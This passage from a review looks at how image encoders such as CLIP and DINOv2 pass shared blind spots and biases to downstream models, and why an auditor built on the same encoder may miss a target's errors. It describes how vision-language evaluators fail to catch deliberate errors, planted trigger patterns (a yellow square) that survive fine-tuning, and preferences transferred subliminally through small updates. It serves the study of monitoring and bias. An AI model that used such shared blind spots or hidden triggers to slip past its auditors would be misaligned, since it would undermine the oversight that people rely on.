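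On ImageNet, probes on some caption-trained encoders exceeded 80% accuracy at identifying compression, sharpening and resizing, compared with 17%, 33% and 33% from guessing. Self-supervised encoders generally did worst. Interpolation was the hardest to identify for every group, but the best encoders still scored well above the 25% expected from guessing. The training objective was not the only influence, since many label-trained ConvNeXt encoders also scored high.

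To test for camera properties, Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 photographs from Flickr. Some subjects are photographed more often with certain cameras, so they covered the central 95% of each picture to stop the probe from using the subject. Random guessing among the nine manufacturers would be right 11% of the time. The probe was right more than 20% of the time with every caption-trained encoder and more than 30% with some, while no self-supervised encoder reached 30%. The gaps between the groups were smaller than for processing, and for some camera properties the probe did best with self-supervised encoders.

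A probe shows that information is present, but not that it affects anything else. Ramos and colleagues therefore also counted how many of each photograph's nearest neighbours, the photographs with the most similar representations, came from the same type of camera (smartphone or not). For the ten nearest neighbours, the shares were as follows.

| Encoder | Pretrained on | Neighbours from the same camera type |
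|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (336-pixel version) | captions | 70.0% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | captions | 59.0% |
| MoCo v3 ViT-B | altered copies | 58.3% |
| ConvNeXt-B | labels | 57.1% |
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | altered copies | 54.1% |
| ViT-H/14 | labels | 53.1% |

CLIP stands out, but the other caption-trained encoder, SigLIP, is barely ahead of the self-supervised MoCo v3. The pictures were also uncovered this time, so part of CLIP's 70.0% may reflect what people photograph with their phones.

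A further test ruled that out. The team photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera, and used each photo to search for the other one of the same subject. Every encoder did worse when all the wrong answers came from the same type of camera as the search photo than when they came from the other type. Scores fell the most for caption-trained encoders, one of which went from nearly perfect to below 85%.

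Processing can also change which object a classifier reports. Ramos and colleagues classified each test photograph by the labels of its nearest neighbours in a reference collection. In one version, the reference photographs with the correct label had the same processing as the test photograph and all the others had different processing. The other version reversed this. An encoder that ignored processing would score the same in both, but caption-trained encoders' scores differed greatly between the two, especially when the processing was compression. Self-supervised encoders' scores differed least. When the team assigned the processing at random, accuracy was typically only slightly below normal. A standard robustness test, which alters images without regard to their labels, would therefore miss most of this effect.

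### Missing alterations or correlated data?

Ramos and colleagues suggested that caption-trained encoders are sensitive to image processing and camera properties because their training lacks strong alterations. They tested this by training a CLIP-style encoder on about 15 million images with and without DINOv2's colour changes and blurring. These alterations greatly reduced both the probe's accuracy on processing and the effect of processing on classification. The reductions were smaller and less consistent for camera properties. SigLIP doesn't fit the explanation well because it retains less information about compression than other caption-trained encoders, even though its training also lacks strong alterations.

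In their follow-up, Stojnić and colleagues attribute the sensitivity to correlations in the training data. The two explanations are compatible, since a correlation makes a trace useful during training and altering the images makes it harder to use. When the team added recolouring, greyscale conversion and blurring to the training of an ImageNet classifier, a probe's accuracy on compression fell from 37.3% to 30.7% (chance is 17%). The gap between the two versions of the nearest-neighbour test fell from 2.7 to 1.4 percentage points, and ordinary accuracy fell by 0.9 points. Correlations may also explain why self-supervised encoders keep some traces. Both copies of a photograph come from the same camera, so a trace of that camera helps to match them.

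Removing the traces from the training data may be difficult. Stojnić and colleagues trained another classifier only on images generated by Stable Diffusion, all saved with the same compression, and it was about as sensitive to the traces as one trained on real photographs. They suggest that Stable Diffusion had reproduced traces from its own training data.

### Which auditors can detect a compression shortcut

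Suppose most cow photographs in a training set come from a website that compresses them heavily, and most camel photographs come from one that doesn't. A target built on CLIP could learn to tell the animals apart partly by compression. As in the watermark example, an auditor built on DINOv2 could flag the target's mistakes but would be unlikely to find their cause.

If the target uses DINOv2 and the auditor uses CLIP, the weak trace of compression in DINOv2 protects the target from this shortcut, because a head can't rely much on a feature that its encoder barely represents. The auditor might discover that compression and animal are correlated in the data, but the target would make little use of the correlation. If both use DINOv2, the auditor misses the correlation, but the target mostly can't exploit it either.

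When the auditor and the target both use CLIP, whether the auditor finds the problem depends on its method. A probe trained to identify compression could reveal it. An auditor that labels animals by their nearest neighbours could be misled by compression just as the target is, and would then confirm some of the target's errors. The auditor needs to be sensitive to traces of compression and able to separate them from the animal.

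This sensitivity is useful for some audits. Stojnić and colleagues found that networks trained on data in which compression correlated strongly with category were noticeably better at detecting AI-generated images. They think this partly explains why deepfake detectors built on frozen CLIP work well.

### When an encoder gives a spurious feature too much weight

An encoder can also represent a spurious feature so strongly that it crowds out the core one. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for such cases in encoders trained without task labels, among which they count CLIP. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its owner. The researchers used BiLRP, which attributes the similarity between two images' representations to pairs of regions, one from each image. It can show, for example,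 that two photographs of trucks have similar representations mainly because both contain a logo.

PubMedCLIP is a version of CLIP fine-tuned on radiology images. BiLRP showed that it represented X-rays of COVID patients as similar largely because of text printed on the images. A classifier trained on these representations reached 88.6% accuracy, averaged over patients with and without COVID, but its performance differed between the two sources of X-rays. The first source contained only negative X-rays, and the classifier got all of them right. In the second source, which was more varied, it wrongly reported COVID in 10 of the 25 negative X-rays (40%).

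The encoder may be only part of the cause. Every positive X-ray in the classifier's training set came from the second source and 94% of the negatives came from the first, so a classifier built on any encoder might have learned to tell the sources apart. Kauffmann and colleagues report no results for other encoders on this task.

Their experiments with ordinary photographs do compare encoders, all with the ResNet-50 architecture. They trained linear classifiers to distinguish eight kinds of truck and sixteen kinds of fish. Many garbage trucks in the photographs carried a text logo in one corner, so they added a similar logo to every truck photograph in the test set. For fish, they selected photographs that also showed people and reweighted the classes so that a person's presence no longer predicted the type of fish. One of the encoders, Barlow Twins, is trained on altered copies of images,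 much like SimCLR.

| Encoder | Trucks | Trucks with added logo | Fish | Fish with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Trained on labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

With the logo added, 55.1% of CLIP's errors were other trucks misclassified as garbage trucks, compared with less than 15% for the other encoders. An auditor that built its own truck classifier on CLIP would probably make many of the same errors. An auditor that used SimCLR would be less accurate overall, but the logo would hardly affect it.

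Kauffmann and colleagues trace these differences to the pretraining objectives. Text and faces help match a photograph with its caption, so CLIP's training amplifies them. SimCLR and Barlow Twins are trained to match crops of the same picture. A person in the middle appears in most crops and is enough to match them, while a logo in the corner is often cropped out.

SimCLR and Barlow Twins share no weights, but in the fish results, more than 70% of the errors with each were wrong guesses of one of the six types of fish that most often appear with people, against 55.4% for the encoder trained on labels. This matters for audits because it suggests that two encoders trained separately with similar alterations can still lead classifiers to make the same mistakes. The evidence is stronger for Barlow Twins, which scored 81.1% on fish without people. SimCLR scored 78.4% on those, about the same as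 with people, so its lower accuracy may have another cause. The encoder trained on labels also had an advantage because its pretraining included these categories.

CLIP's problem with logos was fairly concentrated in a few groups of units. Removing the five early-layer groups that responded most to text raised accuracy on trucks with logos from 80.5% to 85.0%. Removing twenty groups raised it only to 81.2%.

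Inspection tools can have similar faults. PatchCore looks for manufacturing defects by using features from a pretrained network to compare parts of an image with parts of images of flawless products. When Kauffmann and colleagues replaced a crude method of shrinking the photographs with a better one that removes fine noise, PatchCore's average F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.92 to 0.85. For toothbrushes it fell from 0.89 to 0.64, possibly because thin bent bristles no longer registered in the pretrained network's features. Blurring all images before training and testing raised the average to 0.96.

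### Hospital signatures in pathology encoders

PubMedCLIP got its reliance on text from CLIP, according to *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, an account of this work by BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers are based. The account describes encoders like CLIP as a "single point of failure" for the models built on them.

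Some of the same researchers have since found a related problem in pathology. Laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue in slightly different ways, so their microscope images differ slightly too. In *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025) tested 20 pathology encoders on tissue from 34 medical centres. According to BIFOLD, the representations revealed which hospital an image came from with 88–98% accuracy. In one case, a classifier labelled clearly malignant tissue as normal because it came from a hospital that the classifier had learned to associate with healthy tissue.

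Encoders trained with text reports were among the most robust of the 20, but in the tests by Ramos and colleagues, encoders trained on captions were the most sensitive. Correlations in the training data might explain the difference, since a pathology report describes the disease and rarely gives the encoder a reason to record the stain. Larger encoders trained on more varied data also did better. Corrections applied after training reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

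All 20 encoders had some weakness of this kind, so a hospital could give its auditor a different pathology encoder from the target's and still end up with two models that depend on the same laboratory signature.

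## How CLIP's blind spots reach the models built on it

CLIP is the best test of how far an encoder's failures spread, because so many systems contain its image or text encoder. Since 2023, researchers have found inputs that CLIP represents as nearly identical, tested other systems on them, and tried to repair the encoder. The other systems often failed, but CLIP seems to be only one of the causes.

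### Different descriptions, similar representations

Text-to-image generators such as Stable Diffusion turn a prompt into a representation, often with CLIP's text encoder, and produce an image from it. If two prompts with different meanings have nearly the same representation, the generator will tend to produce the same kind of image for both, and at least one will be wrong. *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) calls this erroneous agreement and introduces a program that searches for it.

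The program searches a collection of sentences for the 150 pairs with the highest CLIP similarity, skipping pairs that a second text encoder also represents as similar. A language model reads these pairs and describes the kinds of difference that CLIP misses, then writes new pairs of each kind. GPT-4 described 14 kinds, including negation and the difference between "a few" and "many". Without the 150 pairs to read, language models named only 2 of the 14 kinds, so the program did more than repeat known weaknesses.

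Tong and colleagues compared 100 of the new pairs with 100 baseline pairs, which the program had written after reading random pairs of captions. For each pair, they picked a generator at random from Midjourney 5.1 and three versions of Stable Diffusion. Two of the researchers judged the pictures without knowing which group they came from. At least one picture was wrong for 80% of the new pairs, compared with 20% of the baseline pairs.

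This is a large gap, but prompts about negation, number or position might be hard for any generator. Tong and colleagues therefore tried 27 prompts from their paper's figures on two generators that use other text encoders. DeepFloyd, which uses the T5 encoder, failed on 70.8% of them, and DALL-E 3, which uses a proprietary encoder, failed on 69.3%. The researchers had chosen these prompts for figures that showed failures, and some might have succeeded on a second attempt with the same generator, so the drop from 100% to about 70% doesn't measure CLIP's contribution. Tong and colleagues suggest that the training data of different encoders may have similar gaps.

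The program found eight kinds of failure in T5, two of which did not appear in CLIP. One of those two was ambiguous pronouns, which led to wrong pictures from DeepFloyd but not from the CLIP-based Stable Diffusion XL.

### Different photographs, similar representations

*Eyes Wide Shut?* applied the same idea to CLIP's image encoder. The researchers searched ImageNet and a collection of web images for "CLIP-blind pairs", which have a cosine similarity above 0.95 under CLIP ViT-L/14 and below 0.6 under DINOv2 ViT-L/14. They looked for the visible difference in each pair and wrote a simple question about it, such as whether a dog faces left or right. The resulting benchmark, MMVP, has 150 pairs and 300 questions, one for each image. A model scores on a pair only if it answers both questions correctly, so random guessing between two options would score 25% on average.

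People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly, so they got at least 91% of the pairs right. Of the chatbots tested in late 2023, only GPT-4V, with 38.7%, and Gemini scored above 25%. Swapping the order of the answer options hardly changed GPT-4V's score.

GPT-4 sorted the questions into nine visual patterns:

- orientation and direction
- the presence of specific features
- state and condition
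- quantity
- position and relations between objects
- colour and appearance
- physical structure
- text
- viewpoint

The researchers built a second benchmark, MMVP-VLM, to test whether larger encoders avoid these problems. A CLIP-style model must match two photographs with two short descriptions, and there are 15 such pairs for each pattern. They tested ten models, the largest with about five billion parameters. Larger models and more training data helped with colour and state, but the other seven patterns remained difficult for all ten. The original CLIP ViT-L/14 matched 19.3% of pairs correctly, and the best model matched 39.3%.

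The researchers then compared each chatbot's scores on the nine patterns with CLIP's. The correlation was 0.87 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.71 for InstructBLIP, both of which contain a CLIP image encoder. They concluded that CLIP's weaknesses carry over to the chatbots.

### How much of the failure comes from CLIP?

MMVP contains only image pairs that CLIP represents as similar and DINOv2 does not, so CLIP was almost certain to do badly. A search for the reverse would collect pairs that DINOv2 confuses. MMVP therefore can't show how often CLIP misses a visible difference in ordinary photographs, or that it misses more than DINOv2 does. But nobody chose the pairs because LLaVA-1.5 got them wrong, so its low score still needs an explanation.

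The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because each is based on only nine data points. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.71 over nine points runs from about 0.1 to 0.9. The data are also noisy. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) warns against interpreting MMVP-VLM scores for single patterns, since one pair out of 15 moves a score by 6.67 percentage points. *Eyes Wide Shut?* also reports pattern scores for two versions of CLIP ViT-L/14, one for images 224 pixels wide and one for 336. The correlation between these closely related models works out to only 0.21. A correlation of 0.87 between CLIP and LLaVA-1.5 is therefore hard to interpret as a sign of shared weights.

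Among chatbots whose encoders are not public, the correlation with CLIP was 0.79 for Google's Bard, 0.72 for Gemini and 0.31 for GPT-4V. The figures for Bard and Gemini are about as high as those for the two chatbots known to use CLIP. *Eyes Wide Shut?* interprets Bard's result as a sign that CLIP's limitations also affect closed models. Bard may have used a similar encoder, but some patterns may also be difficult for vision models in general, as negation seems to be for image generators.

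A good part of the early failures must have come from how the language model used the encoder's output. The best evidence comes from systems that share the encoder and differ in everything else. Li and colleagues also converted MMVP into a matching task, and CLIP got 14.0% of pairs right. Three chatbots that use the same CLIP encoder with frozen weights got 30.7%, 36.0% and 50.0%. *Eyes Wide Shut?* reports that the first LLaVA got 6.0% of MMVP pairs right and LLaVA-1.5 got 24.7%, with a CLIP encoder of the same size and the same image resolution.

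Li and colleagues also point out that *Eyes Wide Shut?* measured similarity only between CLIP's summary vectors, which these chatbots do not use. *VisualScratchpad* (2026) examined MMVP pairs to find out why chatbots confuse them. It found mostly colours and simple patterns in CLIP's early layers, objects in the middle layers and whole scenes in the late ones, which might explain why small details are hard to extract from the end of the network.

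As with left and right, zero-shot CLIP would be a poor auditor for these chatbots. A further experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that switching to patch vectors would not be enough. They trained LLaVA-1.5 to output one vector for each image and compared that vector with captions, as CLIP does. On pairs that differ only in left and right, this version scored 95.1% when it received the question along with the image, and 0% without the question. An auditor that computes one vector per photograph before receiving a question could miss details that the target can use.

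### What adding DINOv2 gained and cost

If CLIP leaves out details, a second encoder might supply them. *Eyes Wide Shut?* tested this by giving LLaVA both CLIP and DINOv2 features, most simply as a weighted average. LLaVA got 5.5% of MMVP pairs right with CLIP alone, 18.7% with 75% DINOv2, and 13.4% with DINOv2 alone. Across the same three settings, its score on an instruction-following test fell from 81.8 to 75.8 to 68.5. CLIP's features are easier for a language model to use, probably because CLIP learned them together with text.

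A better method kept the two sets of features separate and alternated them in the language model's input. LLaVA then got 16.7% of pairs right and followed instructions no worse than before, but it had to process twice as many image vectors. LLaVA-1.5 improved from 24.7% to 31.3%, or ten more pairs out of 150. It also made slightly fewer errors about which objects were present, but its scores fell from 61.3 to 58.7 on reading text in images and from 67.7 to 65.4 on MMBench, a general benchmark.

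The researchers had used DINOv2 to select the pairs, which gave its features an advantage on this benchmark. But MAE, which played no part in the selection, helped nearly as much at lower resolution (27.3%, compared with 28.0% for DINOv2), which supports the view that the second encoder added something useful. However, Li and colleagues raised LLaVA-1.5's score by about six points without a second encoder. They changed only how the model's words are selected, giving the image more influence. CLIP's output must therefore have already contained some of the missing details.

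### Repairing CLIP

Later work has tried to make CLIP itself capture the details it misses. In *un²CLIP*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) started from unCLIP, a type of image generator that produces a picture from CLIP's representation of a photograph. Any detail that the representation lacks, such as which way an animal faces, can come out differently in the new picture. They froze the generator and fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder so that the generator could reconstruct the original photographs more accurately. This training aims to increase the mutual information between the photograph and its representation. Freezing the generator also helps keep the image encoder's representations compatible with CLIP's text encoder.

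The repaired ViT-L/14 got 32.6% of MMVP-VLM pairs right, up from 19.3%. Its orientation score fell from 13.3% to zero, but that is a change of only two pairs. Training LLaVA-1.5 with a repaired encoder raised its MMVP score from 24.7% to 31.3%. *Eyes Wide Shut?* had reached the same score by adding DINOv2, although the two experiments used language models of different sizes. DIVA, an earlier repair, also brought LLaVA-1.5 to 31.3%, even though its version of ViT-L/14 scored only 25.9% on MMVP-VLM, so a better encoder score does not reliably mean a better chatbot.

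An experiment by Li, Zhao and colleagues shows again that information has to be in a usable form. When they trained the generator along with the encoder, the reconstructions were slightly more accurate, but the MMVP-VLM score was only 27.4%. They attribute the low score to the encoder moving away from its original representation space, where the text encoder could interpret its output.

Repairing CLIP does not automatically fix existing systems. Tong and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that developers would have to retrain most models built on CLIP to work with new representations. Until they do, a team could use a repaired encoder in its auditor while the target still contains the original. The auditor would then catch some details that the original summary vector misses, but would still get about two thirds of the MMVP-VLM pairs wrong.

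### CLIP-style encoders in 2026

Researchers still use these benchmarks. *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (2026), for example, uses MMVP to test whether chatbots notice fine visual detail. But the chatbot scores in *Eyes Wide Shut?* date from 2023, so they don't show how well current frontier models would do.

Encoders trained on captions remain the strongest choice for chatbots. When Yang and colleagues ranked their 210 small vision-language models by average score on 11 benchmarks, the top 46 all used such encoders, mostly SigLIP 2 and the CLIP-style MetaCLIP family. The original CLIP ViT-L/14 reached 25th place. Developers now use newer weights, but most of the best encoders still learn by matching images with text, so they may fail to encode some of the same details as CLIP.

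DINOv2 did worse, mainly at reading. With Qwen2.5-1.5B as the language model, the ViT-L/14 versions of the two encoders compare as follows.

| Benchmark | CLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 11 | 49.8 | 43.1 |
| Reading text in photographs (TextVQA) | 32.6 | 10.8 |
| Whether an object is present (POPE) | 89.2 | 89.9 |
| Questions about scenes (GQA) | 51.3 | 49.8 |

Either DINOv2's features contain little of the text in an image, or a small language model can't extract it. Either way, a team that replaced CLIP with DINOv2 in its auditor might catch a target's mistake about orientation but miss its reliance on a printed logo.

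### Vision-language models as evaluators

Vision-language models increasingly act as auditors by grading the answers of other chatbots or the pictures of image generators. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) introduces FOCUS, a benchmark that tests how well they do this. Gemini models produced a good output for each of 600 questions about images and 750 prompts for image generators, then made altered versions with deliberate errors, such as a labrador in place of a dalmatian or a shadow that points towards the light. People checked the altered outputs, which numbered more than 4,000.

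Four models served as evaluators. In one set-up, the evaluator scored each output separately, and the team counted an error as missed if the altered output got the same score as the good one. In another, the evaluator saw both versions and had to pick the better one. The table gives the share of errors each evaluator missed with the simplest instructions.

| Evaluator | Text answers, scored separately | Text answers, compared | Generated images, scored separately | Generated images, compared |
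|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.3% | 13.1% | 46.2% | 31.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.1% | 15.7% | 53.6% | 31.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.6% | 22.8% | 53.1% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40.6% | 14.3% | 54.8% | 32.8% |

The figures for separate scoring probably understate the problem. The benchmark also includes harmless changes, such as paraphrases, which should not affect the score. GPT-5.4 gave the same score to 47.8% of text answers with harmless changes and to 44.1% of those with real errors. Its scores changed almost as often for harmless changes as for real errors, so it may have appeared to catch some errors only because its scoring is unstable.

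Khan and colleagues show that current evaluators have serious blind spots, but do not isolate a shared encoder as the cause. They didn't compare evaluators that share the target's encoder with evaluators that don't. The errors were also deliberate, whereas a test of shared blind spots would need errors that a target makes because of its own encoder. Some of the results suggest other causes. Each evaluator, with the same encoder, missed far fewer errors when it could compare two versions. Evaluators sometimes described an error in their written explanation but did not lower the score. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had written both the good answers and the errors in them, missed the fewest errors in the table. It may have had an advantage because the benchmark contains only errors that a Gemini model could produce on request.

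## What fine-tuning keeps and what it overwrites

LLaVA-1.5 uses CLIP's image encoder without changing its weights, but many developers train their copy of an encoder further. An auditor and its target can then start from the same weights and end up with different ones. Whether they still miss the same things depends on how much training changed each encoder and on what the training data contained.

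### How far each method can move a representation

Developers adapt encoders in three main ways, and *Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Using Vision Foundation Models* (2026) applied all three to DINOv2, CLIP and an ImageNet classifier. Training only a head leaves the encoder as it was. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, lies between the two. It keeps each original weight matrix W and adds a trainable correction:

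W′ = W + BA.

In a medium-sized vision transformer, W might be 768 × 768. With a rank of 8, B is 768 × 8 and A is 8 × 768, so the developer trains 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824, or about 2% as many.

The correction depends on the layer's input z only through the eight numbers in Az. If two inputs z and z′ differ only in a way that A discards, so that A(z − z′) = 0, then W′(z − z′) = W(z − z′). So if the original layer gives both inputs the same output, the adapted layer does too. But training determines which eight directions A keeps, and small changes in many layers can add up to a large one.

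This limit matters more for some encoders than for others. *RandLoRA* (2025) fine-tuned encoders on 21 datasets and found that LoRA came closer to full fine-tuning's accuracy on DINOv2 than on CLIP. A small update also leaves less for an auditor to detect. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) measured bias in language models by comparing their internal representations before and after fine-tuning, and the method was less reliable with LoRA.

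A small update can still carry an unwanted bias. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) studied language models that pick up another model's preference for an animal by training on that model's seemingly unrelated output. The preference transferred most strongly when the update had rank 1 and more weakly as the rank rose to 256. Full fine-tuning on the same amount of data did not transfer it.

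### Why features missing from the new data can survive

Most research on inheritance concerns biases, where a pretrained model gives too much weight to a spurious feature, rather than details the model misses. Biases matter for audits too, because two models that inherit the same bias will tend to make the same mistakes.

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) explain in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* why either might survive, using a linear classifier with weights w. For a training input x with label y (0 or 1), the gradient of the loss is

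(σ(w·x) − y) x,

where σ(w·x) is the predicted probability of label 1. Every update is therefore a multiple of a training input. If a direction v is at right angles to all the training inputs, plain gradient descent never changes w·v. Such directions always exist when there are fewer training examples than input dimensions.

Suppose one corner of every new photograph is black, with pixel values of zero. Fine-tuning will not change the weight that pretraining gave that corner, so the classifier will still rely on the corner if the weight was large and ignore it if the weight was zero. Deep networks are not linear, so this example is only a reason to expect similar behaviour from them, and Salman and colleagues went on to test for it.

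### Planting a bias in a pretrained model

The researchers pasted a yellow square onto some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, without changing any labels, and trained a ResNet-18 on the result. They then adapted this network to other datasets in which no training image had the square. To measure the inherited bias, they used the attack success rate,

Pr[ C(T(x)) ≠ y | C(x) = y ],

where C is the adapted classifier and T adds the square. This is the share of correctly classified images that the classifier gets wrong once the square is there. A square can cause errors just by covering part of the picture, so the team also measured the rate for a network pretrained on clean ImageNet.

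With a frozen encoder, the bias transferred to every target dataset reported. It also transferred with full fine-tuning, but less. Marking even a small share of the dog photographs was enough to cause the transfer, and marking more did not consistently strengthen it. Adding the square at random to the new training images, so that it no longer predicted anything, removed the bias when all the layers were trained, but not completely when the encoder was frozen.

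The result for full fine-tuning may depend on the network's architecture. The team repeated the basic experiment with several other architectures, using CIFAR-10 (50,000 small training images in ten categories) as the target dataset. With full fine-tuning, all of them were less affected by the planted bias than ResNet-18 was. With frozen encoders, the bias transferred in every architecture.

Salman and colleagues also found biases that nobody had planted. An ordinary ImageNet classifier tends to predict "chainlink fence" when a picture contains a chain-like pattern. CIFAR-10 has no such category, but after they fine-tuned the classifier on it, adding the pattern to test images shifted its predictions towards one of the ten categories. This happened whether they froze the encoder or fine-tuned the whole network. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch were not affected.

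### Correcting inherited bias with a few more photographs

Wang and Russakovsky (2023) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*. They pretrained one ResNet-50 to classify celebrity portraits as men or women, and three others to recognise hats, fringes or chubby faces. They then fine-tuned all layers of each network to recognise 11 other attributes, with 1,024 portraits per attribute. They measured bias as the difference between women and men in the rate of false positives, such as detecting earrings where there were none.

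The network pretrained on gender ended up more biased than the others on earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes, but not on seven other attributes. It was more likely to inherit bias when the attribute correlated strongly with gender, was harder to see than gender, or had few training images. The gap in bias between the gender network and a comparison network closed at about 512 training images for earrings and about 4,096 for eye bags. At that point the choice of encoder no longer mattered, but the networks still had whatever bias they learned from the new data.

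Wang and Russakovsky next changed the data. They set up a task in which women made up 20% of the people with eye bags, and fine-tuned MoCo, a self-supervised encoder, on training sets with different shares of women. They varied the share by either choosing new photographs or reweighting the existing ones. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random face with eye bags above a random face without them.

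| Women among training faces with eye bags | AUC, new photographs | False-positive gap | AUC, reweighted | False-positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | −0.46 | 0.892 | −0.45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 | 0.886 | −0.34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.86 | −0.17 |

Using new photographs to go from 20% to 30% cut the gap by about two fifths without reducing accuracy. But the gap combines the encoder's bias with the bias in the fine-tuning data. These changes directly affect the bias in the data, so a smaller gap doesn't show that fine-tuning erased what the encoder had learned.

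Another of their experiments comes closer to testing a blind spot. They fine-tuned two encoders to recognise household objects in Dollar Street, a collection of photographs from homes around the world. One had been pretrained on ImageNet, whose pictures come mostly from richer regions, and the other on GeoDE, which is more geographically varied. With 128 fine-tuning images, 10% of them from Dollar Street, the ImageNet encoder's top five predictions included the right object 8.4% of the time, compared with 13.1% for the GeoDE encoder. Increasing the Dollar Street share to 20%, or about 13 more images, raised the ImageNet encoder's figure to 21.7%.

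Full fine-tuning can also undo unhelpful invariances. *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning* (2024) found that encoders pretrained with the wrong invariances for a task could adapt to it, but how far they adapted depended on the amount of data. The experiments used artificial images and compared 200 training samples with 2,000.

### Why the two studies differ

Wang and Russakovsky think Salman and colleagues found more persistent bias because they froze layers. This can't be the whole explanation, since the fence bias survived when all the layers were trained on 50,000 images.

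A more important difference is probably whether the new data contained the spurious feature. Every celebrity portrait shows a man or a woman, so each one gives the network some evidence about whether gender predicts the label. CIFAR-10 has no category for chain-link fences and provides little or no evidence about them. The yellow square also fits this explanation, because full fine-tuning removed the bias when the square appeared at random in the new data.

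In one exception, Salman and colleagues pretrained a network on portraits in which most of the old people were men and most of the young people were women, then fine-tuned all its layers on 10,000 portraits balanced by age and gender. The network remained more sensitive to gender than one pretrained on balanced data. Fine-tuning on balanced data may therefore reduce an inherited bias without removing it, at least in a ResNet-18.

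### Do large encoders move less?

An encoder's associations might change less during fine-tuning if it was pretrained on more data. Ranjit, Ray and colleagues (2023) tested six encoders in *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning*. They measured how similar each encoder's representations were within a group of images, such as cars with women, and between groups, such as cars with women and cars alone. They repeated this after fine-tuning on COCO, a set of about 200,000 everyday photographs, or on the much larger Open Images. The table gives the rank correlation between the similarities before and after, where 1 means fine-tuning left their order unchanged. BiT is a ResNet-50 pretrained on the full version of ImageNet, which has about 21,000 categories.

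| Encoder | COCO, within groups | COCO, between groups | Open Images, within groups | Open Images, between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.929 | 0.867 | 0.429 | 0.650 |
| BiT | 0.893 | 0.800 | 0.952 | 0.748 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.857 | 0.867 | 0.667 | 0.545 |
| SimCLR | 0.893 | 0.817 | 0.714 | 0.671 |
| MoCo | 0.714 | 0.367 | 0.667 | 0.266 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.714 | 0.067 | 0.810 | 0.343 |

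Ranjit and colleagues conclude that CLIP and BiT, which had the most pretraining data and the strongest initial gender associations, also kept those associations best after fine-tuning on COCO. The evidence for this is weak. An ordinary ResNet-50 matched CLIP's between-group score, and on Open Images CLIP had the lowest within-group score of any model. The reported significance levels imply that each correlation is based on only 7 to 12 points.

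A high score also doesn't mean that a particular bias survived. Before fine-tuning on COCO, BiT represented cars alone as more similar to cars with men than to cars with women. Afterwards the two similarities were about equal, although BiT's overall score was 0.8.

### Evidence from newer models

In large models, fine-tuning often seems to change the later layers most. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) compared two fine-tuned versions of OpenVLA, a robot-control model built on a 32-layer language model, and found that they differed mainly in the last third of the layers. Four versions fine-tuned on different sets of tasks had cosine similarities of at least 0.998 in the middle and 0.973 to 0.992 at the end. These scores compare activations averaged over many images, so they could miss differences in how the versions represent individual images. *What Happens During Finetuning of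 Vision Transformers* (2023) applied Nanda and colleagues' measure of shared invariances and likewise found that invariances in the early layers were the most likely to carry over.

A model's answers can improve while its representations barely change. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B with rank-4 LoRA to answer questions about diagrams. The answers became more accurate, but linear probes recovered about as much information from the model's representations as before. The study notes that such probes might miss nonlinear changes.

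In *From Global to Local* (2025), Ramos and several co-authors tested whether chatbots that accept images inherit social bias from their image encoders. They connected ten CLIP encoders, similar in accuracy but different in bias, to the same language model. They froze the encoder and the language model and trained only the projector between them, always on the same data. None of 28 comparisons found a significant correlation between an encoder's bias and the finished system's, and the strongest correlation was 0.61. With only ten encoders, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

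The ten systems also became more alike. The researchers compared which photographs each system represented as similar, and the average agreement between systems rose from 0.940 for the original encoders to 0.994 after the projector. They argue that this makes the original bias largely irrelevant. The convergence is also a concern for audits, because two systems with different encoders could become alike if their developers use the same language model and training data.

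### Do models with shared parts fail on the same inputs?

*Picking on the Same Person* tests what it calls the component-sharing hypothesis, that systems which share training data or a pretrained model will fail the same people more often. Its measure divides the observed rate of joint failure by the rate expected if failures were unrelated:

H = Pr(all models fail) / [Pr(model 1 fails) × … × Pr(model k fails)].

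For the two models described earlier, which each fail on 10% of inputs and fail together on 6%, H is 6. A value of 1 means no more overlap than chance. The highest possible value depends on the error rates. It is 10 for two models that each fail on 10% of inputs, and 2 for two that each fail on half.

To test the effect of shared data, the researchers trained simple models on census, credit and law-school records. Each model predicted something different about the same people, such as whether they had a job or health insurance. The models either all learned from the same records or each learned from its own records from the same source. H was generally higher with the same records, even where error rates were nearly identical, so comparing accuracy alone would have missed the difference.

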